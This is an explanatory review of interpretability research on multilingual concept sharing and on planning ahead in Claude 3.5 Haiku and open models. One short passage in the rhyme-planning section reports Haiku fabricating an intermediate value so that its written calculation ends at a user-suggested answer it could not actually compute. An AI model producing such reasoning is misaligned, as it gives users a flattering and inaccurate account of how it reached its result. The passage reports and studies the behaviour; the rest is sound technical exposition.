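In September 2025, Anthropic's researchers measured overlap again and found that it rises with the length of the text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) considers two explanations. Longer texts might produce more stray activity, such as features that respond weakly by accident or that track position in the text. Or the model might build a fuller representation of the content as it reads, one that is shared across languages.

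To decide between the two explanations, the researchers compared single sentences from paired English and French paragraphs. Last sentences are not longer on average than first sentences, so stray activity should affect both equally. Last sentences usually overlapped more with their translations than first sentences did. Between unrelated paragraphs, first sentences tended to overlap more than last ones. Both results favour the second explanation. By the end of a paragraph, the active features seem to depend more on what the particular text is about and less on what all texts have in common.

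Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates as preliminary. If the finding holds, overlap scores from texts of different lengths are not comparable. There may also be another reason for a gap between models, because a model that is worse at following a paragraph might build up less of this shared representation by the end.

### English as the default output

Researchers disagree about whether multilingual models "think in English". Lindsey's group cite *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), a study of open models by Schut and colleagues, as evidence that models favour English representations. They also cite Wendler and colleagues, who take the middle position that the representations are multilingual but lie closest to English.

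According to "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", Haiku uses multilingual features in the middle of its computation, while English has an advantage at the output. The multilingual features that promote words for "large" often have a stronger direct effect on the English words than on the French or Chinese ones. To produce "grand", the model relies more on additional features that promote "large" in French.

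The features for an English quotation mark made "large" more likely mainly by suppressing other features, which promote the word for "large" in French and related languages and make the English word less likely. Their direct effect on the features that promote "large" in English was weak and mixed. English therefore behaves like the model's default output language.

This could explain some of the disagreement. One common method, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to the activity of a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring words. If multilingual features connect more strongly to English words than to others, the logit lens would list English words even when the features respond equally to every language. An English word in that list would then be weak evidence that the model has translated the text into English.

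Lindsey's group leaves open whether English is the default in other models, and whether a model trained on a more even mix of languages would have a default.

### Knowing the language and writing in it

A later experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 complicates the idea of language as a single separate part. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the residual stream that tends to make the model produce that token, immediately or later in the text. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts, so the direction represents a general readiness to use the word. Researchers can then swap one word's direction for another's in the model's activity.

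*J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage without naming the language. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, Claude named García Márquez, and when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. After the researchers swapped Claude's internal direction for Spanish with the one for French, Claude named Victor Hugo but still continued the passage in Spanish.

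So the representation that Claude used to answer a question about the language was not the one that determined which language it wrote in. In Haiku, by contrast, the researchers changed the answer's language by swapping features in the first few layers that detect the language of the text. The models and methods differ, but the results are compatible if a model has more than one representation of a text's language and each swap changes only some of them.

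The same research also reports a success rate for swaps of this general kind, which the three-language antonym experiments do not. Exchanging the directions for two concepts, such as France and China, should change the answers to questions about a country's capital, language and continent. The swap produced the appropriate new answer in 76 of 192 trials at ordinary strength and in 101 at double strength. These rates do not carry over directly to Haiku, which was studied using features rather than the Jacobian lens. They do suggest that a concept can be available to many computations without all of them using it in the same form, and that a few successful swaps are a poor guide to how often others will work.

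## Do small open models share concepts across languages too?

Researchers have looked inside open models with about 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and nearly all of them share some representations across languages. This was uncertain because Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its active features between translations than Anthropic's 18-layer research model did. If size were the reason, open models with a few billion parameters or fewer might have handled each language largely on its own. Studies disagree about how much the open models share, partly because they measure it in different ways.

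### The antonym prompt in open models

The most direct comparison would repeat Haiku's "opposite of small" test on an open model. After Anthropic published its method, several groups rebuilt the attribution-graph tools for open models, beginning with models of 1B and 2B parameters. In their joint overview of that work, Lindsey and colleagues link to a graph for Gemma 2 2B on the French prompt `Le contraire de "petit" est "`, but they do not analyse it or count its features. Showing that the model shares concepts across languages would require graphs for the same sentence in other languages and a count of the features they have in common.

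*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studied the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with 54 prompts, covering six words (big, small, fast, slow, hot and cold) in nine languages, including Hindi and Arabic. It traced circuits through the model's own neurons without an added dictionary network, so dictionary size can't have affected the result. It then measured how well each neuron's activity separated the prompts by language, by word and by attribute, and found neurons of all three kinds, including one in the last layer for Chinese output. So an 8B model also represents the language of an answer separately from its content, at least in part.

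### Grammatical features in two 8B models

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, measured sharing over many more languages. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and of Aya 23 8B, a model built for 23 languages. Using sentences in those 23 languages labeled for grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense, they trained a linear probe for each property in each language. They then estimated how strongly each SAE feature influenced each probe and kept the 32 most influential features.

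These lists overlapped by up to 50% for the same property in different languages, by the measure Anthropic used for Haiku. Two lists of 32 features overlap by 50% when they share about 21. One feature was on the gender list in all 15 languages that mark gender. Lists for different properties overlapped by 13.9% on average.

Brinkmann's team then removed every feature that was on the lists of at least two languages. In Llama 3, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, which is close to chance. Because a feature shared only by French and Spanish could meet this criterion, the team also tried removing only the quarter of these features that mattered in the most languages and had the strongest effects. Accuracy fell to 64%. The probes therefore relied mainly on a small group of features shared by many languages.

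In a translation test with English, French, German and Turkish, boosting or suppressing just one such feature often changed the tense, number or gender of the output, usually without changing the other two. This often failed for some properties, and the researchers had to tune the strength for each property and language. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

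The SAEs' training text was mostly English, which might inflate the overlap. An SAE trained on little Finnish has few chances to learn a feature that is active only in Finnish. But the team checked that the SAEs reconstructed other languages well, so the SAEs probably didn't miss much.

### Shared circuits in models of 0.5B to 3B

Even smaller models reuse some of the same attention heads in different languages. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 560 million parameters. They gave it sentences to complete in English and Chinese, such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, and earlier work had shown how GPT-2 finds it. Some heads detect that one name occurs twice, others turn attention away from that name, and a third group copies the other name.

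For each head, Zhang's team counted how often it contributed strongly across 50 examples. The counts for English and Chinese had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 for the English sentences and an unrelated English task. So which heads contributed strongly depended more on the task than on the language, although some heads seem to be active on almost anything.

The team then compared GPT-2 small, trained on English, with a Chinese-only model of the same design. The two models used nearly the same procedure, though they had no training text in common. A similar procedure in two languages is therefore weak evidence of sharing, because a model could learn it separately for each language. The evidence in BLOOM is stronger because the same individual heads carry out the procedure in both languages.

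A second task required a past-tense verb, which English marks with an ending and Chinese does not. In the chat-tuned Qwen2 0.5B, the heads that copy the verb mattered in both languages, while other heads and the last MLP layers mattered mainly in English. Without those MLP layers, the model's top answer was right on 18% of the English examples, down from 58%, and on 24% of the Chinese examples, down from 25%. The Chinese result is weak evidence because the model got most of those examples wrong even with the layers intact.

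*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) tested the same idea on 29 languages and models from five families. The researchers prompted each model to conjugate verbs, as in "I walk" and "she walks", and used activation patching to measure how much each attention head affected the verb's ending. The important heads were strongly similar across the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, and much less similar in languages such as Chinese, whose verbs do not change. English verbs change only after "he", "she" or "it", and in those cases the important heads for English were more like those for the 24 languages. The researchers kept only prompts that the models completed correctly, so the results don't measure how well the models know each language.

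### The training text

Most of these models were trained on far more English than any other language, so their shared features might be English features that they reuse for other languages. Testing this requires changing the training text, so Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. One had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters and was trained on web text. The other had 4 layers and about 68 million parameters and was trained on translated children's stories. They trained four versions of each, with English making up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text and German, French, Arabic and Chinese splitting the rest equally. They also trained a 12-layer model on only those four other languages.

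They trained cross-layer transcoders on these models and gave each feature a multilingual score. If p is the share of a feature's active text passages that come from each language, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{\text{languages}} p \ln p$$

A feature that is active only on French text scores 0, and one that is active equally often in all five languages scores 1. A feature split evenly between English and French scores ln 2 / ln 5, or about 0.43.

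In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. Haiku's overlap followed the same curve. The share of English in the training data barely affected the curve, and even the model never trained on English had it, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. Llama 3.2 1B, included for comparison, also showed it. A model therefore does not need a dominant language to share representations across languages in its middle layers. Brinkmann's comparison also supports this, since the overlap was about as large in Llama 3 as in Aya 23.

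The 4-layer models did not show the curve, and all their layers had similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum size for the curve to appear. The 4-layer models also learned from simpler stories, so the training text, the number of layers, or both could be the cause. Similar scores across layers do not rule out shared features.

The score measures where a feature is active, not whether it means the same thing in each language. A feature that activates at the start of a passage would score high without representing any concept. The team's attribution graphs help address this by showing groups of multilingual features that lead to particular answers. For each prompt, the features in the graph were mostly language-specific at the start and end and multilingual in between.

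The late layers also determine the output language. A few features in these layers are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. When the researchers switched off one language's features and added another's, words in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking. Getting the right word usually took further changes. The dominant language had fewer of these features than the others, which fits the finding that English is Haiku's default output.

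Harrasse's team also report that the language-specific features of the other four languages overlap with those of English by about 77% when English is 20% of the text and 84% when it is 90%. They take the increase as a sign that more English text pulls the other languages towards English. But they count a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the passages that activate it are in that language, so a feature can be specific to two languages only if each supplies exactly half. That definition can't produce overlaps of 77% or more, so it is unclear what the figures measure.

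The amount of training matters as well as the mixture. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared checkpoints of BLOOM, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The copy saved after 341 billion tokens shared many more features across languages than the one from 55 billion, although both did about equally well on the grammar test. The increase was largest for languages in the Latin script. Most of the features Hindi shared with the other languages were for punctuation and brackets. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) followed EuroLLM, a European multilingual model, through training. It averaged the model's representation of a word over several languages and inserted the result into a prompt that asked for a translation of a different word. If the model then output the inserted word in the target language, the representation did not depend on one language. By this test,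 shared concepts arose early in training.

These two results are compatible if sharing begins early and continues to spread. They also mean that small models may share less because developers often train them on less text.

### The tokenizer

A tokenizer, which splits text into tokens for the model, can favour some languages. Harrasse and colleagues trained theirs on equal amounts of all five languages, but it still split Arabic words into small fragments. Their graphs for Arabic show the layers up to layer 3 putting the words back together, which leaves fewer layers for the meaning. When they trained a model further on Arabic, German or Chinese, features in the late layers changed most. The team interpret this as a better connection between the shared middle layers and the words of that language.

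Shared tokens could also cause a model to share concepts across languages, since each token starts with the same vector in both. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) tested this by training models on pairs of languages and varying which tokens they shared. When the languages used the same tokens for words of similar meaning, the model's middle layer represented those words more alike than dissimilar ones, by 1.3 to 5.1 standard deviations. When the languages shared no tokens, the gap was 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations. Shared tokens therefore strengthen concept sharing, but some of it arises without them.

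Differences between tokenizers could explain part of the difference between model families. The first two generations of Gemma have a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) points out that many non-English words therefore have their own token. Gemma models may need less computation to reassemble words than models with smaller vocabularies.

### Shared knowledge that weaker languages fail to reach

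A model can hold a fact in a shared form and still fail to use it in some languages. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues asked the chat-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. It answered Washington in English and Toronto in Italian. The same neurons represented America in English, Chinese and Arabic, but one attention head picked out the America neurons for the English question and the Canada neurons for the Italian one. When the researchers increased the America neurons' activity tenfold and suppressed the Canada neurons, the model answered Washington to the Italian question.

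If attention is the problem, retraining a few attention heads should help. Sun's team trained only the 40 heads that mattered most, using 2,000 Japanese questions that the model got wrong but could answer correctly in English. On a test in eight languages, average accuracy rose from 15.3% to 18.6%, and Japanese accuracy rose from 10.0% to 20.3%. Training the whole model instead raised Japanese accuracy to 22.4% but cut English accuracy from 23.0% to 12.3%.

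However, training 100 heads from the bottom of the ranking raised the average to 17.6%, about two thirds of the gain from training the top-ranked heads, so much of the improvement did not depend on finding the right heads. After the repair, the model still answered more than 70% of the questions incorrectly in every language, including English. The Anna Faris case is good evidence that misdirected attention can hide a shared fact, but it only weakly supports the claim that this explains most of the gap between languages.

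### Features that match but are not interchangeable

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether features active in two languages have the same function in both. They had five models solve school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese and, for each model, kept only the problems it solved in all six. They trained SAEs on each model's activations during its reasoning, with 128 features active at each token, and counted how many of these features were active in both languages of a pair.

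| Model | Problems solved in all six languages | Activity records used to train the SAEs | Active features shared, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 151 | 2.8 million | 11–62% |
| Qwen3 4B | 202 | 5.4 million | 13–51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 0.8 million | 4–6% |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 63 | 1.2 million | 1–17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 137 | 2.0 million | 87–96% |

Gemma and Llama are similar in size, but Gemma shares about 20 times as many of its features across languages. Bogdanov and Huang conclude that sharing depends more on the model's architecture than on its scale.

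However, Gemma's figure needs a baseline, like the unrelated paragraphs in Anthropic's test of Haiku. According to Bogdanov and Huang, Gemma shares about 90% of its features whichever problem it is solving. If so, most of the overlap does not reflect the problem's content. Their swap test supports this. They took the features active in both languages and replaced their values in one language with the values from the other, which should have little effect on the prediction if the features are interchangeable. In Gemma, taking the values from a different problem disturbed the prediction no more than taking them from the same problem.

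The swaps often did harm, changing Gemma's most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. They changed Llama's in only 9% to 18% of cases, but the researchers replaced only about 5 to 8 features there, compared with more than 110 in Gemma. Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second kind of SAE, whose training rewards similar features for the same problem in all languages. This made the representations look more alike in nearly every layer of every model, but made the swaps less harmful in only some. In Gemma, it made them more harmful in all 16 layers. Similar activity therefore doesn't reliably indicate the same function, and this caveat also applies to the overlap scores for Claude.

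Llama's low figure is an equally doubtful measure of how much the model shares across languages. Llama solved the fewest problems in all six languages, so its SAEs had the least text to learn from, and all of that text was worked maths. Other methods found much more sharing in the same family, including the multilingual middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B and the grammatical features of Llama 3 8B. The features that models shared most consistently in the maths test marked things like the end of a sentence or the step from reasoning to answer.

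### Comparing sizes within a family

Few studies measure sharing at several sizes of one model family, and none of those described here repeats Anthropic's test with translated paragraphs. The two Qwen3 models in the table have about the same share of features common across languages, though the smaller model has the higher maximum. They differed more on the swap test. In layers where the languages had less than 20% of their features in common, each swapped feature disturbed the 1.7B model's prediction by 26 to 46 units on the researchers' scale, compared with 7 to 17 for the 4B model. In layers with 40% or more in common, the two models were about level. The smaller model may therefore share as many features but use them less uniformly across languages. Two models are too few to tell whether size causes the difference.

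*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* reports that the circuit for matching a verb to its subject is similar across languages in Gemma 2B, and gives evidence of similar behaviour in Gemma 7B. This rough comparison gives no sign that sharing across languages needs the larger model.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) made the most careful test of size in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They studied Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B and two multilingual models, mGPT 1.3B and tiny-aya 3.4B, using pairs of sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". For each language, they trained a method to find a single direction in the residual stream where swapping the activity from one sentence to the other changes "is" to "are". They then tested each direction on the other languages, for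 15 languages and three kinds of grammar.

In all four models, the directions transferred much better across languages than to unrelated tasks. The researchers found no significant effect of model size on transfer at any of the nine sentence positions they tested. They had expected more transfer in smaller models, which have less room for separate mechanisms for each language, but at seven of the positions the estimates showed somewhat more transfer in larger models. With only four models, all between 1B and 3.4B parameters, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

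Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar, and at three of the nine positions this dependence was slightly stronger in the larger models. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared Llama 3 models up to 70B, looking for the layers whose activity best indicates how likely an answer is to be right. Related languages, such as French and Spanish, shared many of these layers, and the pattern was much clearer at 70B than at 8B. English shared few of them with Indian or African languages. Which layers work best is only loosely connected with whether concepts are shared, but both results suggest that sharing in larger models may depend more on how closely languages are related.

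Anthropic, by contrast, found that Haiku's lead over its 18-layer model was largest for the pairs that include Chinese. The results may differ because Boguraev's team studied grammar, which varies a lot between distant languages, while Anthropic compared paragraphs with the same content in each language.

Small models do share concepts across languages. A 12-layer model with 178 million parameters has such concepts even without English in its training text, and models between 0.5B and 8B use them to conjugate verbs, copy names and find opposites. There is less evidence that these concepts are weaker in small models. Qwen3 1.7B tolerated swaps less well than Qwen3 4B, but sharing in BLOOM grew with training while its size stayed the same. It is also unclear whether small models share fewer concepts, because the studies mostly tested grammar, common words and simple facts, which appear often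 even in a small model's training text. A 70B model could share a rarer concept across languages while a 2B model has it only in English. Testing this would require the same concepts, the same languages and dictionaries of comparable coverage at each size.

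## How does Claude 3.5 Haiku plan a rhyme?

A model that writes one token at a time could still choose a word long before writing it. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this by having it complete a rhyming couplet. The prompt contained the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

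The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot. A model could improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads up to it. Improvising seems more likely for a system trained mainly to predict the next token, but it can fail. After "His hunger was like a raging", the obvious next words are "fire" and "storm", and neither rhymes with "grab it".

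Anthropic's researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They predicted a circuit with two parallel paths that meet at the last word, one promoting words that make sense and the other promoting words that rhyme.

### Candidate words on the line break

The researchers built an attribution graph for "rabbit", tracing back from that word to the features that had led to it. Some of the most important ones were active on the line break, a token of its own that the model processes after the first line and before the second. The main path has three steps:

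1. Features active on "it", at the end of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et".
2. The rhyme features activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features are active on the line break.
3. At the last position before the rhyme, the candidate features activate other features that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

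The full graph also contains features for parts of words, such as the "ab" sound that both candidates share with "grab".

The candidate features are ordinary word features. The team found one for "green" in another poem, and it is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, even when the word is misspelled. Such a feature counts as part of a plan because of where it is active and what it does there. At the line break, "rabbit" has not yet appeared in the text and is not a plausible next word. Haiku also had features for two candidates active at once, which Lindsey's group take as a sign that the model was weighing alternatives and not just predicting its own future output.

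Language models often seem to store information on punctuation and line breaks, as Marks and Tegmark found for full stops. Haiku's features for harmful requests are often active on the line breaks after a user's message. Lindsey and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the line breaks between paragraphs contained information about the topics of later paragraphs.

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so this one shows that the "rabbit" features affect the last word, but not why the model attends to the line break at that point.

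### Changing the last word

The team then tested the plan by changing features in Haiku itself, looking for both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model's internal representation of a later word causes it to produce that word. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose earlier words that lead up to the later one. The planning site is the position whose activity carries the plan and drives the later output, and the graph suggested that this was the line break.

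The researchers first tested forward planning. At the line break, they suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme, or injected features for other words and rhymes, and measured how likely each possible last word became. These changes strongly affected the probabilities. When they suppressed "rabbit" and let Haiku write the line again, it ended in "habit". When they injected "green", Haiku wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. This suggests that the rhyme influences the line mainly by determining which candidate words Haiku chooses at the line break. If Haiku also checked strictly for a rhyme at the last word, "green" should have been harder to produce, although a strong enough injection could have overridden such a check.

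They then repeated the intervention at each token in turn, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features, injecting "green", and measuring the probability of a different last word. Only the intervention at the line break had an effect. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so there was nothing to suppress at other positions. Injecting "green" could in principle have worked anywhere, but it had no effect even right before the last word.

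Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, separates three claims in this experiment: that steering works at a single position, that this position is the line break, and that features for the planned word are already active there. The first claim alone would be compatible with improvisation, because if the only effective position were right before the rhyme, steering might just push a word directly into the output. Steering at the line break can change the rhyme only if its effect lasts through the whole second line.

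### Writing towards the planned word

To test for backward planning, Lindsey's group built another graph, this time for the word "like" in the middle of the second line. The "rabbit" features on the line break also influenced this word, activating features for comparisons that are normally active before phrases such as "like a". A comparison is a convenient way to link a man's hunger to a rabbit, but the line can call hunger a habit without one. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku's wording in the middle of the line changed to fit "habit".

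The researchers also repeated the earlier interventions and let Haiku write a whole new second line, drawing 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each last word came up. Haiku restructured the line to suit the new ending, so the features on the line break affect the line's structure as well as its last word.

Haiku also worked backwards from a target in a calculation. The researchers gave it a problem involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote 0.8 as an intermediate value, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The graph contained features for dividing 4 by 5, and suppressing them made an answer beginning with 8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. The user supplied the target in this case, whereas Haiku produced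 its own candidates in the couplet.

### The test on 25 poems

The rhyme experiments so far all use one couplet. For a broader test, the team injected the "rabbit" or the "green" feature before the second line in 25 randomly sampled poems. Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

One published example of successful injection used a poem that opened with moonlight. Without an injection, Haiku's second line ended in "night". After the "green" injection, the line was "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and after the "rabbit" injection it ended with "a lone white rabbit". Both injected words came at the end of the line, but they could have appeared anywhere in it if the injections had only made Haiku more likely to mention them. In small open models, for instance, Jacopin found that steering at the line break mostly made the injected word come first.

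In one listed success, injecting the "rabbit" feature produced a line ending in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word. It is unclear whether the 70% includes endings like this.

The figure also rests on a small sample. If every poem received both words, 70% is 35 cases out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 81%. Both words are easy to place at the end of a line, since almost any landscape can be green or contain a rabbit. The rate might be lower for words that are harder to place.

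The test measures whether Haiku can use a planned word that researchers have inserted, not how often it makes plans of its own. The closest the team comes to estimating that frequency is its remark that it found features for planned words in about half of the poems it investigated.

### How far the evidence goes

For the other half, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku may not always plan, or that their transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words. The second explanation is credible because the transcoder is incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues report that Haiku's largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer research model's largest transcoder. In Claude 3 Sonnet, rare concepts were the least likely to have their own feature. If the same is true of Haiku's transcoder, a poem that Haiku plans around an unusual word could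 look improvised.

Feature splitting may also hide plans, because a planned word might activate different features in different poems. Ameisen's team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature that promotes "during" covers only some contexts. The "green" feature is some evidence against such splitting in planned words, since it came from one poem and worked in others.

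The strength of the steering is another uncertainty. Jacopin points out that the rhyme study gives neither steering strengths nor baseline probabilities, which makes it hard to repeat or compare with other results. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc. To add a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often set it well above its typical activation, and they usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They suspect strong interventions are necessary because each one captures only part of the mechanism. Results obtained this way show that Haiku can build a line around a word represented on the line break, but they are weaker evidence of how firmly its own plans, at their normal strength, determine what it writes.

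On the other hand, the rhyme experiments measure the right thing, the model's output. Some of an intervention's effects on other features follow almost automatically from how the researchers apply it, so confirming them proves little. Lindsey's group therefore regard changes in output as the most important check, and in these experiments a person can see the changes by reading the text.

The couplet was also selected from the roughly one in four prompts on which the graphs were informative. Lindsey's group write that even in successful cases, the graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The interventions leave little doubt that Haiku planned this rhyme, but the couplet can't tell us how much Haiku plans when it writes an essay or a program.

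Outsiders cannot rerun the experiment because Anthropic has published neither Haiku's parameters nor the transcoder. Jacopin notes that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the result from end to end. According to the joint overview by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, the mechanisms that other groups found with the method in small open models were often less exciting than Haiku's.

Anthropic has found something similar in a newer model with a different tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the tool, which translates a model's activity into English. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. One writes a description of the activity, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone, so training rewards descriptions that preserve information.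 Anthropic's announcement reports that, on a simple couplet, the tool described Claude Opus 4.6 as planning to end the rhyme with "rabbit" before the model wrote the line.

This supports the original finding without depending on the same transcoder, but Anthropic warns that the descriptions are sometimes wrong and looks for confirmation by other methods before fully trusting them. A description also shows only that information is present, which is less than the steering tests show for Haiku. The carrot couplet has been public since March 2025, so if Anthropic used it again, it may have been in Opus 4.6's training text, along with discussions of the rabbit.

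### Whether planning needs a large model

Lindsey and colleagues did not compare planning across model sizes. They compared Haiku with a smaller, 18-layer research model only on how many features a text and its translation share. Ameisen's group compared the two models on addition and found similar kinds of features in both, though less precise ones in the smaller model, which got 98.6% of two-digit sums right, compared with 100% for Haiku. Neither group reports testing the smaller model on a rhyming couplet.

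Lindsey's group leave open whether planning appears gradually or abruptly as models grow or as training proceeds, and whether the answer depends on the kind of planning. They mention one earlier study that found no evidence of planning in small models and tentative signs that larger ones look further ahead. They also ask how a model could represent a more complicated plan. Haiku's plan for the couplet was a few words, each with its own features, but a fixed set of features could not cover every possible plan for an argument or a story.

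The couplet shows that Haiku planned at least some of its rhymes, but not that planning requires a large model. A smaller model might also plan, or it might improvise. Studies of open models disagree. Hanna and Ameisen found little planning when Qwen3 models completed couplets, whereas *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports results similar to Haiku's in models with 1B to 32B parameters.

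## From what size do open models plan a word ahead?

Haiku had to plan a whole line ahead for its couplet, but a model can also plan just one word ahead. In English, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, so a model that writes "an" before "accountant" has anticipated a word it has not yet written. Two groups used this rule to look for planning in open models. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models made such choices reliably only at 14B parameters and above, while *What's the plan?* reports signs of planning in models as small as 1B. Most of this gap arises because the two groups measured different things.

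### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen use the term latent planning only when a model plans both forward and backward, as Haiku did with its rhyme. There must also be at least one other token before the planned word for the plan to influence.

Requiring backward planning excludes many cases of forward planning. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" first whatever the capital was called, so the representation of Austin probably doesn't help produce that token.

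A successful probe is also not enough to show forward planning, because a probe could predict far ahead in a sequence such as 0, 2, 4, 6, which needs no planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals the model would choose, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect). They then replaced the activity at that token, in every layer, with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the other animal, and most kept the original one. The model could still read the story's first sentence, so it may have arrived at the same animal again later. Either way, the information the probe found did not determine the choice.

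Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two reasons why a model's activity might help with later tokens. The model might store information that is useless now but useful later (pre-caching), or later steps might reuse whatever helped with the current token (breadcrumbs). They trained some models without the part of the training signal that rewards a step for helping later ones, so these "myopic" models could leave only breadcrumbs.

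On an artificial task that required pre-caching, or computing information in advance for later tokens, the myopic models did little better than a model that always outputs zero, while normally trained models made almost no errors. The difference was small on ordinary text. A myopic model of GPT-2's size (124 million parameters) had a prediction loss of 3.40, compared with 3.28 for a normal model and 5.33 for one that could not use earlier tokens. Wu and his co-authors found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

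Their small gap does not rule out planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. A representation of "accountant" that helps a model choose "an" is useful immediately, so it could arise without pre-caching.

### The a/an test

The test consists of 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue each one with an article and then a particular noun, here "an accountant". Each prompt also contains one completed example to show the format. The right article is "a" for 353 descriptions and "an" for 105, so a model that always wrote "a" would score 77% without any planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall separately for each article. Recall for "an" is the share of the 105 "an" descriptions for which the model writes "an".

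All the Qwen3 models had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The 0.6B and 1.7B models never chose "an", the 4B and 8B models chose it in some of the cases that needed it, and the 14B model had a recall above 0.8 for "an" too.

The smaller models did not fail simply because they didn't know the nouns. Given the correct article, even the smallest models produced the intended noun fairly often, and the larger ones did so more than 80% of the time. Given the wrong article, the best models still produced the intended noun 30% to 40% of the time, resulting in phrases like "a accountant".

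To see how the 14B model succeeds, Hanna and Ameisen built attribution graphs from transcoder features. On the accountant prompt, features for accounting and accountants are active at "is", before the model writes the article. These features activate others that raise the score of "an". The planned-word features are ordinary ones that respond to the word wherever it appears, like the "green" feature in Haiku.

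The researchers then searched for such features automatically. A feature qualified if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or responded to it in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They tested these features in two ways:

- **Removal:** Where a model had chosen the right article, they set the features to zero. The right article became less likely in the "an" cases and hardly changed in the "a" cases.
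- **Boosting:** Where a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied the features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply in the cases that needed it, including in the 4B and 8B models, and slightly more in larger models. The "a" cases again hardly changed.

Removing randomly chosen features occasionally did harm, but boosting them did not help. The difference between the articles makes sense if "a" is the model's default, because the model then needs information about the next word only to choose "an".

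Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation for these results. The direction that a feature for "accountant" writes into the residual stream might happen to raise the score of "an" directly. Together with a general tendency to write some article at this point, that could be enough, without an intermediate step from noun to article. They repeated the interventions while holding all the model's other features fixed, so that the planned-word features could affect the output only directly. Removing the planned-word features then did less damage, and boosting them did harm as often as it helped. Most of their influence must therefore pass through other features, probably including those that promote "an".

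In another check, the researchers boosted the planned-word features while the models continued unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word but rarely put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence that the features don't promote the articles directly.

### Partial mechanisms at 4B and 8B

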